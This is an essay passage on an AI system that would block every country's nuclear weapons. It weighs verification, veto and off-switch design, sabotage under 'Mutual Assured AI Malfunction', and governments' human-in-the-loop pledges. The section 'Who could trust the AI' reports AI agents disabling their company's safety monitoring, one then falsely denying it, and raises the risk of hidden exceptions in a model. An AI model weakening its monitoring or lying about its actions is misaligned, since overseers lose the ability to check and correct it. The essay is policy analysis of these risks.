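Talks between North Korea and the United States failed partly over the order of steps. At the Hanoi summit in 2019, North Korea offered to close its main nuclear complex in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions, but the United States wanted much more disarmament first. In 2022, North Korea passed a law declaring its status as a nuclear-armed state irreversible.

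Ukraine's experience is a good reason to distrust written promises, but a weaker argument against a universal block, which would have taken away the nuclear threat that Russia used to discourage other countries from intervening. Libya's experience is more worrying for North Korea, because NATO defeated Gaddafi using only conventional weapons, and a block would leave American aircraft able to do the same to it.

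### Who could trust the AI

Even a government that liked the idea of a universal block would need to know that the AI blocked every country's weapons. An American AI might contain a hidden exception for American submarines. Checking for one would be hard, because an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that inspectors can't read like ordinary instructions.

Even the system's builder may not fully understand it. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent at their tasks, but had no satisfying explanation. The agents were not built to guard nuclear weapons, and two cases can't show how common such behaviour is.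 Still, a Chinese inspector would have less access to an American AI than OpenAI had to its own agents.

In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. If Washington worries about an American company's influence over its models, Beijing would have much more reason to worry about an American AI that controlled Chinese warheads.

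In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using AI to inspect AI projects. An inspecting system would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project was keeping to its declared limits, so a country could prove it was complying without revealing its secrets. Each government could send its own inspecting system, but the host country would then worry that the system was being used to spy.

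Someone would also need the power to change the AI, because its designers might have made mistakes and states might invent new weapons. If any one of the nine governments could change it alone, and each had a 5 percent chance of misusing that power within ten years, there would be a 37 percent chance that at least one would misuse it. If all nine had to agree, and each had a 10 percent chance of refusing a necessary repair, the repair would be blocked 61 percent of the time.

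Russia and China would probably demand a veto over changes if only five of the nine nuclear-armed states had to agree to them. Governments don't make such decisions independently, and the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India could form a majority and exempt their own weapons.

Such a veto would be less harmful than the one Baruch opposed, because a country could use it to keep the existing rules in place but not to escape them. However, a country could also use it to block the correction of a dangerous fault.

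An off switch raises a similar difficulty. If Pakistan could switch the AI off by itself, it would do so in the event of an Indian invasion, and the block on nuclear weapons would fail when it was most needed. If India also had to consent, neither country could quickly stop an AI that had begun doing harm.

### Rivals can sabotage a one-sided project

China or Russia might sabotage an American project to block nuclear weapons before finding out whether it would also block American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened to give one state dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A project to block only other countries' nuclear weapons would be an obvious target. Their examples of AI-enabled "superweapons" include a missile defence that eliminates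 an adversary's ability to retaliate and sensors that reveal its submarines.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A state would start by spying on a rival's AI project, and might then bribe or blackmail employees to corrupt the project's training data. If that didn't work, it could openly hack the data centres' cooling or power systems, and then bomb the data centres. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI.

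Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists. Data centres above ground can't be defended against hypersonic missiles, and burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A government that knew this would expect its project to fail, so it would not try to dominate its rivals. The threat of sabotage would also give rivals leverage to demand inspections.

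They recommend that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear in advance what each kind of attack would mean and by putting large data centres far from cities. They also suggest a joint off switch. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

Rendall and colleagues are more sceptical of such attacks. A nuclear block might give rivals a stronger reason to attack, but it would not make a cyberattack more likely to succeed.

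The comparison with mutual assured destruction is also weaker than it sounds. A government can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterward, but if it relies on sabotage, it has to discover the project and stop it before it succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has an 80 percent chance of discovering the project in time and a 70 percent chance of then stopping it. The project has a 44 percent chance of surviving, and a builder might accept those odds to gain nuclear dominance.

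Sabotage also protects some states better than others. China and Russia might be able to disable an American project, but Pakistan probably couldn't. Saboteurs also can't easily tell whether a project would block every state's nuclear weapons or spare the builder's own, so they could destroy a universal block too. The builder of a universal block would therefore have good reason to invite inspectors early.

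### What governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire describe how this happened. When McGuire suggested such a promise at the White House in 2021, Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would let AI make these decisions. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review then promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year.

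The United States spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China, which led to the one Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Vaddi sees this as progress but wouldn't call it an agreement, since each government only put the same sentence in its own account of a meeting. The statement was also shorter and narrower than the American policy. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea were not part of any of these commitments.

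Since then, Vaddi says, much of the discussion outside government has been about how to make the promises meaningful. To check them, each country would need to know how the others use AI in their armed forces, and that information is closely guarded. The talks on nuclear risks promised at Shenzhen in November 2026 could address this.

These promises were meant to stop an AI from launching nuclear weapons against human wishes. A nuclear-blocking AI would instead stop a launch that a president wanted. That would still conflict with the American policy, because people would no longer control whether the military carried out the president's order. A government that disliked the block could cite its own promise as a reason to refuse it.

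Vaddi notes that governments want their nuclear weapons never to go off without authorization and always to work when needed. A complete block would make the second goal impossible. An AI that stopped only accidental and unauthorized launches would fit existing policy much better.

McGuire also opposes excluding AI entirely from nuclear command systems, because it could greatly improve early warning. McGuire's clear line is that a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments may therefore accept AI that advises them about nuclear war long before they accept AI that can overrule them.

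### Three ways to get there

Nuclear-armed states could build the block together, adopt it in stages, or have it imposed on them.

| Route | Who has to agree | Main attraction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | All nine, before work starts | Every government can inspect the AI from the beginning | Members may learn how to disable one another's weapons |
| Reciprocal steps | The states taking each step | Cheating early on costs the others little | The last step still removes the whole deterrent |
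| Imposition | Nobody except the builder | No state can refuse | Rivals have strong reasons to sabotage it |

Joint construction would be closest to the Baruch Plan. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a similar idea, an international consortium to lead AI development, but say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project. If the AI worked by finding submarines or breaking into command networks, the states building it would be teaching one another how to carry out a disarming strike. A lock that the owners installed on their own weapons would avoid much of this danger.

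Getting all nine nuclear-armed states to agree would also be difficult. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would is only 13 percent. A shock could improve the odds. Zaidi and Dafoe find that governments took radical plans for international control seriously in 1946 because the bomb was so disruptive and a terrible war had just ended. A nuclear explosion in a future war might have a similar effect, but it might also make governments more determined to keep their weapons.

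Reciprocal steps have a better record. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, which showed that bitter rivals could cooperate. The Reykjavik summit also helped lead to treaties in 1987 and 1991 that eliminated or reduced whole classes of missiles.

States could begin by blocking accidental launches, then exchange data on their warheads, and then let the AI lock a tenth of each arsenal at a time. If one of them cheated, the others would lose only a little before they found out. But nuclear deterrence doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of warheads. After nine steps, Pakistan would still have about 17 usable warheads, enough to destroy several Indian cities. The earlier steps could build the trust needed for the tenth, but the tenth would still take away nearly all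 of Pakistan's remaining deterrent at once.

Only a state with a very large lead in AI could attempt to block nuclear weapons without other states' consent. The other states would have no reason to help maintain the block and would keep looking for ways around it.

The United States, Russia and China could combine these routes by building a block together and imposing it on the other six nuclear-armed states. The three hold about 89 percent of the warheads in military stockpiles and are the most able to sabotage one another's projects. Reagan described a milder version, in which the superpowers would persuade everyone else to disarm. Only three states would have to agree to this approach, but it would disarm Pakistan without its consent, so someone would have to protect Pakistan.

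### When refusing would stop making sense

A government that cares only about its country's safety would do better to accept a universal block if

*nN* > *iL* + *tR*

Here *n* is the yearly chance of a nuclear attack that the block would prevent, and *N* is the damage the attack would do. *i* is the increase in the yearly chance of invasion, and *L* is the damage from an invasion. *t* is the yearly chance that someone turns the block against the country, leaving it disarmed while a rival is still armed, and *R* is the resulting damage.

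Take *N* and *R* as 1,000, *L* as 200 and *n* as 0.5 percent. Avoiding nuclear attack is then worth 5 a year. (These numbers are invented too.)

| Country | Increase in invasion risk, per year | Expected cost of extra invasions | Highest acceptable chance of the block being turned against it, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, behind an ocean | 0.1 percentage points | 0.2 | 0.48% |
| Weak, with a stronger army or allied troops | 1 percentage point | 2 | 0.3% |
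| Weak, without new protection | 3 percentage points | 6 | None: it refuses even a perfectly reliable block |

Pakistan, as it is today, might be the last country to accept. No amount of inspection would persuade it, because it fears the Indian army, not the AI. It would first need a replacement for nuclear deterrence, such as a stronger defence or allies who would really fight. With that protection, its remaining worry would be nearly the same as that of the United States, that someone might take over the AI. Both would want the chance of that to be below about half a percent a year. It would help to give them a veto over changes to the AI and to block every country's nuclear weapons at the same time.

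The comparison also assumes that a country can keep its deterrent by refusing a universal block. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a rival will build a one-sided block, which would do the same damage of 1,000. Accepting a universal block would be worth another 10 a year if it removed that danger. Even the weak country without new protection would then accept if the chance of someone turning the universal block against it was below 0.9 percent.

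Advances in AI could therefore make a universal block more acceptable by making existing deterrents less dependable. But a government with a large lead in AI could exploit this by exaggerating how close it was to a one-sided block. Its rivals might try sabotage instead of agreeing, especially if they thought sabotage would work.

The formula also assumes that a country and its leader have the same interests. North Korea's ruler might consider an invasion as bad as nuclear war, since either would probably end his rule and perhaps his life. If *L* is 1,000 instead of 200, even a one-point increase in the risk of invasion means an expected loss of 10 a year. That is twice the value of avoiding nuclear attack, so he would refuse terms that Pakistan might accept.

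If North Korea refused, the other eight nuclear-armed states could still lock their own weapons and use interceptors against North Korea's, since its arsenal is the smallest and so the easiest to block. But they would need reliable interceptors first, or North Korea would have the only usable nuclear arsenal in the world.
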